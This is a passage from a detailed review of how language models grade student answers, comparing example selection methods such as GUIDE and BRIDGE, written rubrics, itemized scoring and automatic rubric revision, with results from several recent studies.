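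Adding course material to the prompt can even make grading worse. In *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026), three graded examples gave a QWK of 0.587, but adding passages from the lecture notes lowered it to 0.491. Lecture notes cover the subject, but not how many points an incomplete explanation should get. *From Flat to Structural* (2026) proposes storing course knowledge as a graph, because a search that treats each passage separately misses the connections between ideas. This may bring better facts into the prompt, but the model would still lack an example of how the teacher grades.

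When a question has neither graded answers nor written criteria, a program can instead retrieve rubrics for similar questions. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for judging AI systems' replies to health questions. Their program searches for similar questions that have rubrics written by physicians and puts those questions and rubrics in the prompt. Qwen3-14B then writes a new rubric, which another model uses to grade a reply.

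Dhole and Agichtein tested the new rubrics by comparing their scores with scores from the physicians' own rubrics for the same questions. The rank correlation was 0.43 when the model had no examples, 0.47 with rubrics from random questions and 0.55 with rubrics from similar questions. Similar examples had also worked better than random ones with graded answers. The share of the physicians' criteria that the new rubric missed fell from 56% to 41%.

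However, the retrieved rubrics made the model repeat itself more. In a case about a woman in labor at a small rural clinic, one criterion gave 10 points for advising an emergency transfer to a better-equipped hospital, and another took away 10 points for failing to stress the transfer. A reply that omits the transfer can therefore score 20 points lower than one that includes it. A teacher who uses such a rubric for student answers should merge the overlapping criteria first, because otherwise a student may lose points twice for one omission.

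## Choosing examples on either side of a score boundary

Similar answers with different scores are a problem for retrieval, but they can be useful examples when shown together. Suppose a chemistry question asks why sugar dissolves faster in hot water than in cold. The rubric gives one point for saying that the water particles move faster and another for explaining that they hit the sugar more often. One student writes, "Hot water particles move faster, so they hit the sugar more often and it dissolves faster," and earns 2 points. Another writes, "Hot water particles move faster, so the sugar moves faster and it dissolves faster," and earns 1. If a third student writes something like the second answer, a search by similarity may fill the prompt with full-mark answers like the first, leaving the grader without an example of what loses a point.

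Cases like this are behind the objection of Chu, Li and colleagues to nearest-neighbor selection. Their method, GUIDE (Grading Using Iteratively Designed Exemplars), favors boundary pairs, which are pairs of similar answers with different human scores. Answers i and j, with embeddings e and human scores y, form a boundary pair if

cos(e<sub>i</sub>, e<sub>j</sub>) ≥ 0.7 and y<sub>i</sub> ≠ y<sub>j</sub>

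The two sugar answers would almost certainly meet the 0.7 cosine threshold, but so would many less similar pairs, because answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Some boundary pairs will therefore differ in several ways, and it will be hard for the grader to identify which difference accounts for the lost point.

Model graders do seem to be less accurate on partly correct answers. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026), Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues had models judge 152 high-school students' answers to two biology questions against a rubric of ten yes-or-no items. For each item, the prompt contained five randomly chosen answers that met it and five that did not. When an answer met all ten items, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 disagreed with the expert on fewer than 0.2 items on average. When it met four to seven, they disagreed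 on 2.2 to 3.0 items. A second human expert disagreed with the first on half an item or less in that middle range, so the answers were not too ambiguous to grade reliably. GPT-5.2 did no better than the older GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate of the three on one question and by far the least accurate on the other.

More examples helped somewhat. When an answer to the first question met five items, GPT-4o's average disagreement fell from 3.5 items with two examples to 2.4 with ten. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest adding more partly correct answers to the prompt but did not try it.

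### Searching for a good set

GUIDE adapts BRIDGE, a method Wan, Zhou and colleagues designed for reasoning problems (*From Few to Many*, 2025). They found that a few well-chosen examples can work as well as a large collection. On one task, Gemini 1.5 Pro did almost as well with fewer than 20 of the most useful examples as with all 42. Finding them is difficult because a pool of 100 examples contains about 186 billion sets of eight.

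BRIDGE uses Bayesian optimization, a way of searching when each trial is expensive. It first tries some random sets and measures the model's accuracy with each. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts how well an untried set would do and how uncertain that prediction is. The prediction depends on how many examples the new set shares with sets already tried. The next set to try is the one with the highest expected improvement:

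EI(S) = E[max(0, f(S) − f<sub>best</sub>)]

Here f(S) is the uncertain performance of set S, f<sub>best</sub> is the best result so far, and E is the average over the uncertainty. Suppose the best set so far is 70% accurate. A set with a predicted accuracy of 70%, give or take 1 point, has an expected improvement of 0.4 points. For a set predicted at 68%, give or take 6 points, the expected improvement is 1.5 points, so the search tries it first even though its predicted accuracy is lower.

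BRIDGE alternates this search with a rewriting step. The model solves the training problems again with the best set in the prompt, and its correct solutions become the next pool of examples. On 16 reasoning tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 79.6% when the prompt included all the examples it had solved unaided, and 87.1% after two rounds of BRIDGE.

GUIDE changes both steps so that they concentrate on score boundaries:

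1. Start with a pool of graded examples, each with a rationale. If experts have not written any rationales, the model writes them.
2. Try 32 sets of 4 to 16 examples on validation answers, which are human-graded answers reserved for tuning. The search rewards accuracy, small sets and boundary pairs.
3. Create some of the candidate sets by adding an example that forms a boundary pair with one already in the set, or by swapping such an example in.
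4. With the best set in the prompt, give the model each training answer and its human score, and have it write a new rationale that rules out the neighboring scores.
5. Add these rationales to the pool, which holds up to 512 examples and always keeps those from experts. Repeat the process for five rounds.
6. Freeze the final set and use it to grade every new answer.

For the second sugar answer, the rationale might be: "This earns 1 and not 0 because it explains that hot water particles move faster. It does not earn 2 because it never mentions that they hit the sugar more often." An ordinary rationale might mention only the faster particles as a strength, though the full-mark answer includes them too.

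GUIDE gives boundary pairs a modest weight when choosing the best set. For each trial, it draws the weight on accuracy at random between 0.25 and 1, then divides the remainder between small size and boundary pairs, apparently giving four fifths to size and one fifth to pairs. If so, the weight on boundary pairs never exceeds 0.15.

With a fixed set, the program grades every answer using the same examples, whereas retrieval can choose different ones for each answer. A teacher can also read all the examples before grading starts. However, the program cannot look for an example similar to a student's unusual answer.

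The order of a fixed set may matter too. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), a study of interview scoring with Llama models, using one low-scoring, one mid-scoring and one high-scoring example raised QWK from 0.215 to 0.363 on one question. With four or more examples, the model's scores shifted toward the last example's score. GUIDE's sets can be four times that size, so it is worth checking whether shuffling the examples changes the grades.

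### What the experiments measured

Chu, Li and colleagues tested GUIDE with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on three datasets:

- **Physics:** 314 high-school answers about electrical interactions, judged on 11 yes-or-no items.
- **Chemistry:** 163 to 184 answers per task, scored 0, 1 or 2 on four grading tasks.
- **Teacher education:** 229 to 236 answers per task, in which mathematics teachers interpret teaching situations, also scored 0, 1 or 2 on four tasks.

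They used three fifths of each dataset for training, one fifth for validation and held out the remaining fifth. Every prompt included the full rubric. The plain prompt added only the experts' examples, if there were any, and the physics data had none. The table gives exact accuracy, averaged over the items or tasks in each dataset.

| How the examples were chosen | Physics | Chemistry | Teacher education |
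|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Random, same set for every answer | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| As varied as possible, same set for every answer | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Nearest neighbors of each answer | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| BRIDGE | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| GUIDE | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Nearest neighbors did 4 points better than the plain prompt in physics but 11 points worse in chemistry and 7 points worse in teacher education. In chemistry, QWK also fell, from 0.39 to 0.26. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, got gains from similar examples on three other datasets.

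Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. On those datasets the prompt had no rubric, so only the graded examples showed how strictly to grade. Here the rubric was already present, and the plain prompt for chemistry and teacher education also had examples that experts had picked and explained. The nearest-neighbor method used a smaller embedding model than GUIDE, which may have made its matches worse. It also drew on the same initial pool as GUIDE. If that pool contained only the experts' three to five examples per category, the search had few to choose from.

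The small gain from similar examples may be partly due to the grader, GPT-4o-mini. In *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), the same model sorted sentences into subjective and objective ones, and its macro F1 was 0.70 with similar examples and 0.76 with random ones. (Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each category, then averages the categories.) Sorting sentences is a different task from grading, but this result makes the small gain less surprising.

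GUIDE had the highest accuracy on all three datasets, but most of its gain over the plain prompt comes from searching for a good set of examples, regardless of score boundaries. BRIDGE, which ignores those boundaries, accounts for 16 of the 18 points gained in physics, 7 of the 11 in chemistry and 7 of the 12 in teacher education. The rest could come from boundary pairs or from the new kind of rationale, and we can't tell which by comparing GUIDE with BRIDGE.

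Chu, Li and colleagues also counted errors by size. In teacher education, the plain prompt was off by one level on 37% of answers and by two levels on 4%. Nearest neighbors raised these figures to 42% and 5%, while BRIDGE lowered them to 32% and 2%, and GUIDE to 28% and 2%. In chemistry, GUIDE was off by one level on 20% of answers and made no larger errors. Almost every error on these short scales is an error of one level, so the drop in one-level errors mostly restates the gain in accuracy and is not independent evidence that boundary pairs work as intended.

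### How far to trust the gains

Each test set is a fifth of its dataset, which is only 33 to 63 answers per task. The four teacher-education tasks together have about 186 test answers, so GUIDE's 5-point lead over BRIDGE amounts to about nine answers. If the two accuracies are treated as separate samples, that lead is only about one standard error. GUIDE's 12-point lead over the plain prompt is about two and a half standard errors, so chance is a much less plausible explanation for it.

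One of the physics results contains a mistake. On a yes-or-no item every answer is either right or wrong, so accuracy and error must add up to 1, but the published figures for BRIDGE are 0.90 and 0.19. If the accuracy is correct, GUIDE leads by 2 points in accuracy; if the error is correct, it leads by 11. Chu, Li and colleagues cite the error of 0.19, against 0.08 for GUIDE, as evidence for concentrating on boundaries. The 2-point lead is more likely, because BRIDGE's QWK of 0.57 is close to GUIDE's 0.62 and well above the 0.44 for nearest neighbors, which fits an accuracy of 0.90 better.

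The physics scores also look lopsided. An accuracy of 0.92 with a kappa of 0.62 implies chance agreement of about 0.79. If the grader uses each score about as often as the human graders do, one score must hold about 88% of the answers, and always giving that score would be right 88% of the time. This estimate is rough because both figures are averages over 11 items, but it suggests that the plain prompt, at 74%, did worse than a constant guess, and that much of the improvement may come from learning which score is common.

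Searching for examples also risks overfitting. GUIDE tries 160 sets over five rounds on the same few dozen validation answers, so the highest-scoring set may have done well partly by luck. This luck doesn't inflate the published accuracy, which is measured on held-out answers, but it can still lead the search to pick an inferior set. BRIDGE and GUIDE both favor small sets, and Wan and colleagues give overfitting as one of their reasons. RAND, an American research organization, found that automatic prompt optimization for grading underperformed simpler methods, often because it overfitted synthetic validation data, whereas GUIDE tunes its examples on real answers.

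Researchers can also train a model on difficult answers instead of putting them in its prompt. In *Learning from Scoring Disagreements*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen model with a version given only three examples. They collected the answers on which the two versions disagreed most, or on which the fine-tuned version's score was furthest from the human score, and trained the fine-tuned version further on those. On new answers to SciEntsBank questions that appeared in the training data, Qwen3-4B had a QWK of 0.42 with three examples, 0.75 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.77 after the extra training. Here too, focusing on difficult answers added a little to a much larger general gain.

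### Whether the rationales explain the scores

When GPT-4o-mini writes a rationale for GUIDE, it is given the human score and has to justify it. The human grader may have had a different reason for the score, or may have made a mistake. In the sugar example, the grader might have taken off a point because the student never defined "particles." The model would still explain the lost point by the missing collisions, and the prompt would then include a rule that the grader never used.

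Boundary pairs make this problem worse, because a search for similar answers with different scores also finds grading errors. Suppose a course has 1,000 pairs of similar answers to a yes-or-no item, and only 50 pairs deserve different scores. If human graders get each answer wrong 5% of the time, independently, about 90 of the other 950 pairs will have different scores by mistake, along with about 45 of the 50 that deserve them. Two thirds of the apparent boundary pairs would contain a grading error, and the model would have to invent a distinction for each of them. Testing the sets on validation answers should remove some of these pairs, although the validation scores contain human errors too.

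BRIDGE keeps only the problems that the model solved without seeing the answer. This is a drawback for grading, because the answers a grader gets wrong are the ones it most needs to learn from. Wan and colleagues also tested rationales that the model wrote with the correct answer in view. On their 16 reasoning tasks, these gave an average accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 79.6% for solutions the model had found itself and 74.2% for examples without any rationale. Seeing the answer therefore did little harm on those tasks. It may do more harm in grading, because many different faults could explain a score of 1 out of 2, whereas there are few plausible ways to reach the answer to an arithmetic problem.

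Models change their explanations to fit a label. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by older software. The models saw the same summaries with no labels, correct labels, swapped labels or an uninformative badge. Both their verdicts and their explanations shifted toward the labels. The effect was weaker when the models first had to write notes on each criterion, with passages from the document, and could not change them before scoring.

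The same precaution could work for graded examples. The model would list what the answer contains and omits before it receives the human score, and only then use that list to explain the score. Swapping the scores would also be a useful test. If the model's rationale for giving the second sugar answer 2 points is as convincing as its rationale for giving it 1, the latter is not evidence of why the human grader gave 1.

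Even when a model's score is correct, its reasons may differ from a human rater's. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) compares models' reasons with those of one certified rater for 30 emails by students of Chinese. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average cosine similarity between the model's reasons and the rater's was 0.57 when their scores matched and 0.62 when they differed by a point. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 0.60 and 0.61. The sample is small, and cosine similarity can miss a crucial difference between reasons, just as it can when used to choose examples.

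An invented rationale may still improve scoring if it happens to separate the two scores correctly. It is more harmful when a teacher passes it on as feedback, or when a student's answer meets the invented rule but not the real one. A teacher who reads the final 4 to 16 examples can catch both problems in a few minutes.

### The cost of tuning a set

With GPT-4o-mini, optimizing the examples for one item typically cost $5 to $8. For one teacher-education task, trying 160 sets on about 46 validation answers takes roughly 7,400 gradings, not counting the calls that generate rationales. If every item in a rubric needs its own search, the seven-item induction rubric would cost $35 to $56. This is a one-time cost because new answers don't require another search.

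Human grading is the larger burden. Chu, Li and colleagues present GUIDE as a remedy for courses that have few graded answers, but its training and validation sets together contained 130 to 250 answers per task. At a minute each, a teacher would spend two to four hours grading answers to one question, plus any time spent grading held-out answers to check the result. A course with 60 students would need to ask the same question for at least three years to collect enough answers. TeachGrade needed only 20 graded answers per task, which is more realistic for a single class.

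## What a written rubric adds to graded examples

Graded examples are available only after students have answered a question and someone has scored their answers, but a teacher can write a rubric beforehand. The rubric can also include rules that a grader couldn't infer from a handful of scores. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (Poličar, Curk and colleagues, 2025) includes such a rubric from a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana. It gives half a point for each of the two parts of the correct answer, and a quarter of a point for a third statement that deserves partial credit. A thorough answer could meet all three criteria and earn 1.25 points out of 1, so the teaching assistants added a formula for the total. A grader that sees only a stored answer with a score of 0.5 can't tell which part earned the score or work out the formula.

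Unlike the rubric itself, graded examples show how strictly people apply its words. Whether either can make up for the lack of the other depends largely on the kind of rubric.

### Kinds of rubric

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from RAND, used the six-point SAT essay scale. That scale is holistic, and a 4 means "adequate mastery" with some lapses in quality. The induction rubric is instead itemized, with a separate decision for each item.

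Rubrics also differ in how closely they fit the question. The SAT scale suits any persuasive essay, while ISTUDIO, a collection of university students' answers to statistics questions, has a separate scale for each question. Wei, Beckman and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis*, print the scale for a question about using a note-identification test to judge whether a student has a good ear for music. An answer earns 2 points if it names or paraphrases a suitable statistical test, and 1 point if it draws a conclusion from the share of correct notes alone. Both the SAT and ISTUDIO rubrics give one score per answer, but only the ISTUDIO rubric refers to the subject matter being tested. The induction rubric is fairly general, since its seven items fit many different proofs.

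### Seven items on four induction problems

Zhao and colleagues tested the induction rubric on more than 3,000 student proofs of four statements. GPT-4o graded the proofs with and without the rubric, and had five retrieved examples in both cases.

The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE) in percentage points and the share of item decisions that matched the reference. The figures for human graders come from an earlier study by the same researchers.

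| Problem | RMSE, human graders | RMSE, GPT-4o without rubric | RMSE, GPT-4o with rubric | Item accuracy, human graders | Item accuracy, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.20 | 16.38 | 16.72 | 84.1% | 86.4% |
| 2 | 13.58 | 16.67 | 15.91 | 91.3% | 87.7% |
| 3 | 23.55 | 16.30 | 14.91 | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| 4 | 25.56 | 17.60 | 13.67 | 85.8% | 89.9% |

The rubric clearly helped on problem 4, where it cut the error by 22% (t = 4.64, p < 0.001). The improvement on problem 3 was smaller (t = 2.20, p = 0.03) and would not be significant after correcting for four tests. The error fell slightly on problem 2 and rose slightly on problem 1, but either change could be due to chance. Averaged over the four problems, the error fell from 16.7 to 15.3 points, a much smaller drop than retrieved examples had produced on short answers.

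The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the written criteria, because adding the rubric also changed the examples. Instead of a total score, each example came with a record of which of the seven rubric items a human grader had credited, so five examples supplied 35 decisions rather than five numbers. Some of the gain on problem 4 may come from these more detailed labels, or from having the model make seven small decisions instead of estimating a total.

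On three of the four problems, GPT-4o matched the reference on more items than the human graders did. GPT-4o averaged 88.4%, close to the human graders' 86.6%. The researchers' statistical model, trained on embeddings of scored proofs, reached 87.7%.

The total scores differ much more. On problem 4, the human graders got only 4 percentage points fewer items right than GPT-4o, yet their error was almost twice as large. If their wrong decisions had been independent, and too generous as often as too strict, the RMSE with seven equally weighted items would have been

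(100 / 7) × √(7 × 0.142) ≈ 14.2 points

The actual figure was 25.56. If the earlier study also weighted the items equally, the human graders' mistakes on a proof must have tended to go in the same direction. A grader who wrongly denied one item probably denied others as well. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 12.0 points, and its actual error was 13.67, so its mistakes were much closer to independent.

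### Removing the rubric or the examples

In the Ljubljana course, Poličar and colleagues tested prompts with only the rubric, only the examples, and both. Each of the 36 questions had a rubric of one to four yes-or-no criteria and up to ten examples, which were answers that met different combinations of the criteria. More than 100 students answered the questions. Teaching assistants graded 670 of the answers to provide reference scores, and six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and several versions of Meta's Llama 3, graded the same 670.

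Five of the models agreed with the assistants on 85% to 90% of the criteria when given both the rubric and the examples. The smallest, Llama 3 8B, agreed on 75%. The models were too strict with the rubric alone and too lenient with the examples alone. Their strictness was closest to the assistants' when they had both.

The share of correct decisions was nevertheless similar for all three prompts. A grader that gets 12 of 100 decisions wrong is 88% accurate whether it wrongly denies credit ten times and wrongly gives it twice, or makes six mistakes of each kind. But the class loses eight points overall in the first case and none in the second. Combining the rubric with examples apparently evened out the two kinds of mistake without preventing many of them.

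For simple questions, the examples alone worked well enough. For hard and open-ended ones, Poličar and colleagues report that the models graded markedly worse without the rubric because they became too generous. They suggest that answers to simple questions resemble one another, so a few examples cover most of them, whereas longer answers vary too much. This is plausible, but only four questions counted as hard and two as open-ended. The comparison may also favor the rubric, because the assistants had refined its wording on the same answers later used to test it.

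Two more experiments suggest that rubrics and examples work best together. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* tests Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model from 2025, on two sets of school essays. With three examples and a detailed rubric, QWK was 0.64 on one set and 0.66 on the other. Replacing the detailed rubric with a general one lowered it to 0.56 and 0.54. Keeping the detailed rubric but removing the examples lowered it more, to 0.51 and 0.50.

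In *Autorubric* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch added five examples to an itemized rubric for university chemistry answers. Gemini 3 Flash judged each rubric item in a separate request. Its accuracy on 819 decisions rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 decisions but introduced 32 new errors, so some students can lose points they deserve even when examples improve overall accuracy.

### Rubrics written for the question

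Wei and colleagues asked how many examples it takes to match a rubric. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, either a rubric or up to five randomly chosen examples for each of three labels (correct, partially correct and incorrect), for a maximum of 15. The rubric beat the examples by about 10% on ISTUDIO and by about 8% on CLASSIFIES, a newer collection of statistics answers.

On ASAP, a collection of school test answers, the rubric tied for the worst result. The ASAP rubric that Wei and colleagues print gives partial credit when information is "too general, too simplistic, or not supported by the text." This wording could apply to almost any question and doesn't specify which details of the passage a student should mention. Examples of good answers would contain those details.

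Wei and colleagues measured this difference with embeddings. The average cosine similarity between a rubric and the model solution was 0.61 for CLASSIFIES and 0.52 for ISTUDIO, but only 0.23 for ASAP. Three collections are too few to establish a rule, and ASAP differs from the others in its subjects and the age of its students. Still, the comparison suggests that teachers can quickly check a rubric by asking whether it would fit a different question unchanged. If it would, it probably gives the grader little help.

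The examples in this experiment were chosen at random, and retrieved ones might have narrowed the gap. Wei and colleagues also didn't test a rubric and examples together. They found that a model trained on enough examples can do without a rubric. A language model they trained on scored ISTUDIO answers was 85.4% accurate without the rubric and 86.6% accurate with it. GPT-4o mini reached 79.6% with the rubric and without this training. A single class won't produce enough scored answers to train a model this way, so a good rubric is the more realistic option.

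Other comparisons favor rubrics that fit the question. *Rubric Is All You Need* (2025) reports that rubrics written for a specific problem worked substantially better than general ones for grading student code. Dhole and Agichtein found that models told good replies from bad ones better with physicians' rubrics for specific questions than with coarser rubrics or none.

Newer models still benefit from a rubric. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GLM 5 on 1,200 exam answers, most of them short commands. Three instructors had graded every answer. The rubric listed acceptable alternative commands, common mistakes and the points to deduct for each mistake. Adding it to the prompt improved all four models' agreement with the instructors, and it mattered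 more than the choice of model.

Even a strong model cannot predict how many points these instructors deduct for a missing option. However, it is unclear whether the plain prompt in the experiment included a model solution. According to the description, only the prompt with the rubric did, but the printed version of the plain prompt has a place for one too. If the plain prompt lacked it, the model solution may account for part of the improvement.

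### Checklists and graded descriptions

A rubric can fit its question and still leave too much to interpretation. In *ChatGPT for Automated Grading of Short Answer Questions in Mechanical Ventilation*, Jade and Yartsev (2025) had a model grade 557 answers from a postgraduate medical course at the University of Sydney, using the instructors' unchanged rubrics and no examples. They call the model ChatGPT 4o but list its name as GPT-4 Turbo.

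The model's scores agreed poorly with the human grader's. They averaged 1.34 points lower on a ten-point scale, and over 60% differed by more than the one point that the researchers considered acceptable. Running the model five times and averaging the scores didn't solve the problem, because the runs gave similar scores.

Jade and Yartsev then compared four kinds of rubric item. The table gives the average intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when two sets of scores are identical.

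| Kind of item | Example | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | One mark for each of four ways to support breathing | 0.20 |
| General quality levels | Full marks for a correct, detailed and well-structured answer | 0.08 |
| Judgment of evidence | Full marks for describing how the evidence supports a treatment | 0.05 |
| Several qualities in one score | Quality of the answer, with the number and accuracy of the options | 0.04 |

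The checklist did best, but 0.20 is still far too low for an exam. Each kind of item was also used on a different question. Students had to list treatments for the checklist and weigh medical evidence for the evidence item, and weighing evidence is harder to grade with any rubric. A fair test would use both kinds of rubric on the same question. Only one person graded the answers, so nobody knows whether a second expert would have agreed more closely on the evidence item.

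### One prompt or many

If a checklist works better than a broad description, then it might seem best to split every rubric as finely as possible. The RAND experiments point the other way. Dev and colleagues compared five methods:

- **Single rubric:** the model receives the whole rubric and grades the answer in one call.
- **Rewritten rubric:** a model first expands the rubric with more detailed instructions.
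- **Separate calls:** the model judges each rubric item in its own call, and the program adds up the points.
- **Decomposed rubric:** a model turns the rubric into a set of criteria and subcriteria, and a program tunes their weights.
- **Optimized prompt:** a program searches for the wording and examples that work best on artificial answers.

The graders were Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each), all from 2024 and 2025. They were tested on four collections that experts had already graded. One contains 235 school essays, and the other three contain AI output: 596 replies to harmful requests, scored by how far they comply; 48 answers to biology questions; and 70 attempts by AI agents to order a DNA sequence. The table gives the mean absolute error as a percentage of the grading scale, averaged over the five models.

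| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 12.9 | 11.9 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.5 | 45.4 | 18.2 | 11.7 |
| Separate calls | not tested | not tested | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| Decomposed rubric | 15.6 | 25.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Optimized prompt | 25.8 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 19.0 |

The single rubric had the lowest average error on three of the four collections. RAND's headline figure, a reduction of 9 to 25 percentage points, is relative to weaker baseline graders, not the other four methods. The single rubric's lead over those four methods is large for the harmful requests but small for the essays, where the rewritten rubric did almost as well.

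These results are compatible with the case for separate items, because a "single" rubric can contain several items if they share one prompt. For the biology answers, the single rubric listed between 1 and 22 items, each worth one point. The comparison with separate calls therefore shows whether the model should judge the items together or one at a time. Zhao and colleagues' grader judged all seven induction items in one call, so it also used a single rubric by RAND's definition.

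On the biology answers, separate calls lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5% and also helped the two mini models, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the whole list at once. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have difficulty applying many criteria in one prompt. With only 48 answers, most of these differences are within the margin of error.

The decomposed rubric failed for different reasons. Its weights came from 85 answers that a language model had written. With this method, GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 9.0% on artificial essays but 14.2% on real student essays. The experts had also given each essay one overall score, which a weighted sum of subcriteria may not reproduce. For example, a reply that refuses a harmful request should get 0, but a sum could still give it points for being clear and relevant.

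It therefore seems sensible for the model to judge answers the way the human graders did. The experts awarded the biology points item by item, and an itemized rubric worked well there. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* offers some support from interviews that people had scored on nine separate criteria. QWK rose from 0.36 to 0.53 on one question when Llama 3.1 405B was given a separate prompt for each criterion. However, the researchers also cleaned up the transcripts and chose new examples for each criterion, so the separate prompts may not explain the whole gain.

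More detail in a rubric doesn't always help. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that detailed guidelines improved agreement when the model gave one overall score, but short lists of keywords usually worked better when it scored several traits. This fits the weak results of RAND's rewritten rubrics and suggests that a teacher should add words to a rubric only to settle a specific doubt about how to score an answer.

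### What separate items offer besides accuracy

An itemized rubric can be easier to correct than an overall score, even where it is no more accurate. If a model gives an induction proof a score of 60, a teacher can't tell from the score whether the model misread the base case or the inductive step. If the model instead makes a separate decision on each of seven rubric items, the teacher can find the error by comparing each decision with a human grader's. If the model is reliable on the first five items but not on the last two, the teacher can check only those two by hand.

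Rao and Callison-Burch report that, in a set of 100 artificial chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash judged the length of the replies correctly in 81% of cases. It caught 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long, a fault that an overall quality score would have hidden.

Separate decisions also let an instructor change the weights after an exam without regrading it. Students get more specific feedback too, although a model's explanation of a decision may not be its actual reason.

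These benefits shrink if the model's overall impression of an answer affects its score on every item, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) describes a possible case in the grading of second-language writing. Models that gave only an overall score sometimes matched human scores for individual traits better than models that judged those traits directly. The human trait scores were closely related to overall quality, so a high correlation on each trait doesn't prove that a grader can tell a student's strengths from weaknesses.

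Judging each item in its own call should reduce the halo effect, since the call doesn't include the model's other decisions, but the model still reads the whole answer each time. Separate calls also cost more, because a 22-item rubric takes 22 calls per answer instead of one. Neither separate calls nor a single call helps when a correct answer uses an approach that the items don't cover, which is a particular risk with proofs.

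## Revising the rubric from the grader's mistakes

An instructor who notices that a grader keeps misjudging the same rubric item can rewrite the item and grade again. Several systems automate this by comparing the grader's scores with human scores, having a language model explain the differences, and changing the rubric to prevent the same mistakes. *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading* (Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues, 2026) classes these systems as automatic prompt optimization (APO), in which a program repeatedly changes a prompt and measures the effect. RAND's optimized prompts are also a form of APO, but most of the systems described here learn from real answers scored by people rather than artificial ones.

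### One round of revision

The basic loop has six steps:

1. The grader scores a batch of answers that already have human scores, and writes a rationale for each score.
2. The program collects the answers on which the two scores differ.
3. A language model reads these answers, both scores and the rationales, and diagnoses what went wrong.
4. A model rewrites the rubric to fix the problem.
5. The grader scores a separate set of validation answers with the new rubric. The program keeps the new version only if it does better than the old one.
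6. The loop starts again with another batch, until the results stop improving.

In the notation used earlier, where F<sub>θ</sub> is the grader, G the rubric text and a an answer, the program is looking for

G* = argmax<sub>G</sub> (1/N) Σ 1[F<sub>θ</sub>(G ‖ a<sub>i</sub>) = y<sub>i</sub>]

Here y<sub>i</sub> is the human score for answer a<sub>i</sub>, and the bracket equals 1 when the scores match and 0 otherwise. Only G changes, not the model's parameters θ. Ordinary training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter. English text has no gradient, so the written diagnosis guides the changes to G instead.

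Suppose a science question asks why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room. The rubric gives one point for stating that both spoons have the same temperature, and one for explaining that metal conducts heat away from the hand faster. The grader scores 12 answers and disagrees with the human grader on four:

| Answer | Human score | Grader's score | Grader's rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
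| "They're both at room temperature, but metal takes the heat out of your fingers quicker." | 2 | 1 | Does not mention conduction |
| "Metal pulls the warmth from your hand faster than wood." | 1 | 0 | Does not mention conduction |
| "The metal takes your heat away more quickly." | 1 | 0 | Does not mention conduction |
| "Metal is a good conductor, so it is colder than the wood." | 0 | 1 | Correctly mentions conduction |

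The grader made all four errors because it checks for the word "conduct" instead of the idea. A good revision of the second criterion would read, "Give this point for any wording that describes heat leaving the hand faster through metal. The word 'conduct' is not required, and calling metal a conductor is not enough."

The program then tests the new wording on 20 validation answers. With the old rubric, the grader scored 13 correctly. The new wording corrects four scores but makes one correct score wrong, a common side effect that the next section discusses. The total rises to 16, so the program keeps it. This is weak evidence that the revision is better, because if each of the five changes were a coin toss, at least four would be improvements about 19% of the time.

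### Rubrics written from a sample of answers

*Grade Like a Human* (Xie, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early form of this loop that starts from a sample of student answers, without looking for the grader's mistakes. In each round, people score a few answers and give their reasons. A language model then rewrites the rubric to fit these scores for the next round.

The sample should include answers of every quality, so the program grades all the answers with the current rubric, sorts them into score ranges, and draws from each range in proportion to the number of answers in it. If 24 of 40 answers fall in the top range, 12 in the middle and 4 at the bottom, a sample of ten contains six, three and one. A random sample of ten would include no answers from the bottom range 30% of the time.

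Xie and colleagues tested the method with an OpenAI model on six questions from an operating systems course in Hong Kong. The revised rubric lowered the mean absolute error on all six questions, by 2% to 37%, compared with the teaching assistants' detailed rubric. With purely random samples, the error rose slightly on two questions.

For five of six questions from the Texas dataset, however, the mean absolute error was higher with the generated rubric than with the model solution alone, and for two it more than doubled. Xie and colleagues think these questions were simple enough for the language model to grade without detailed criteria. Another possible reason is that the Texas graders were generous, and a rubric that deducts points for each missing detail would be stricter than they were.

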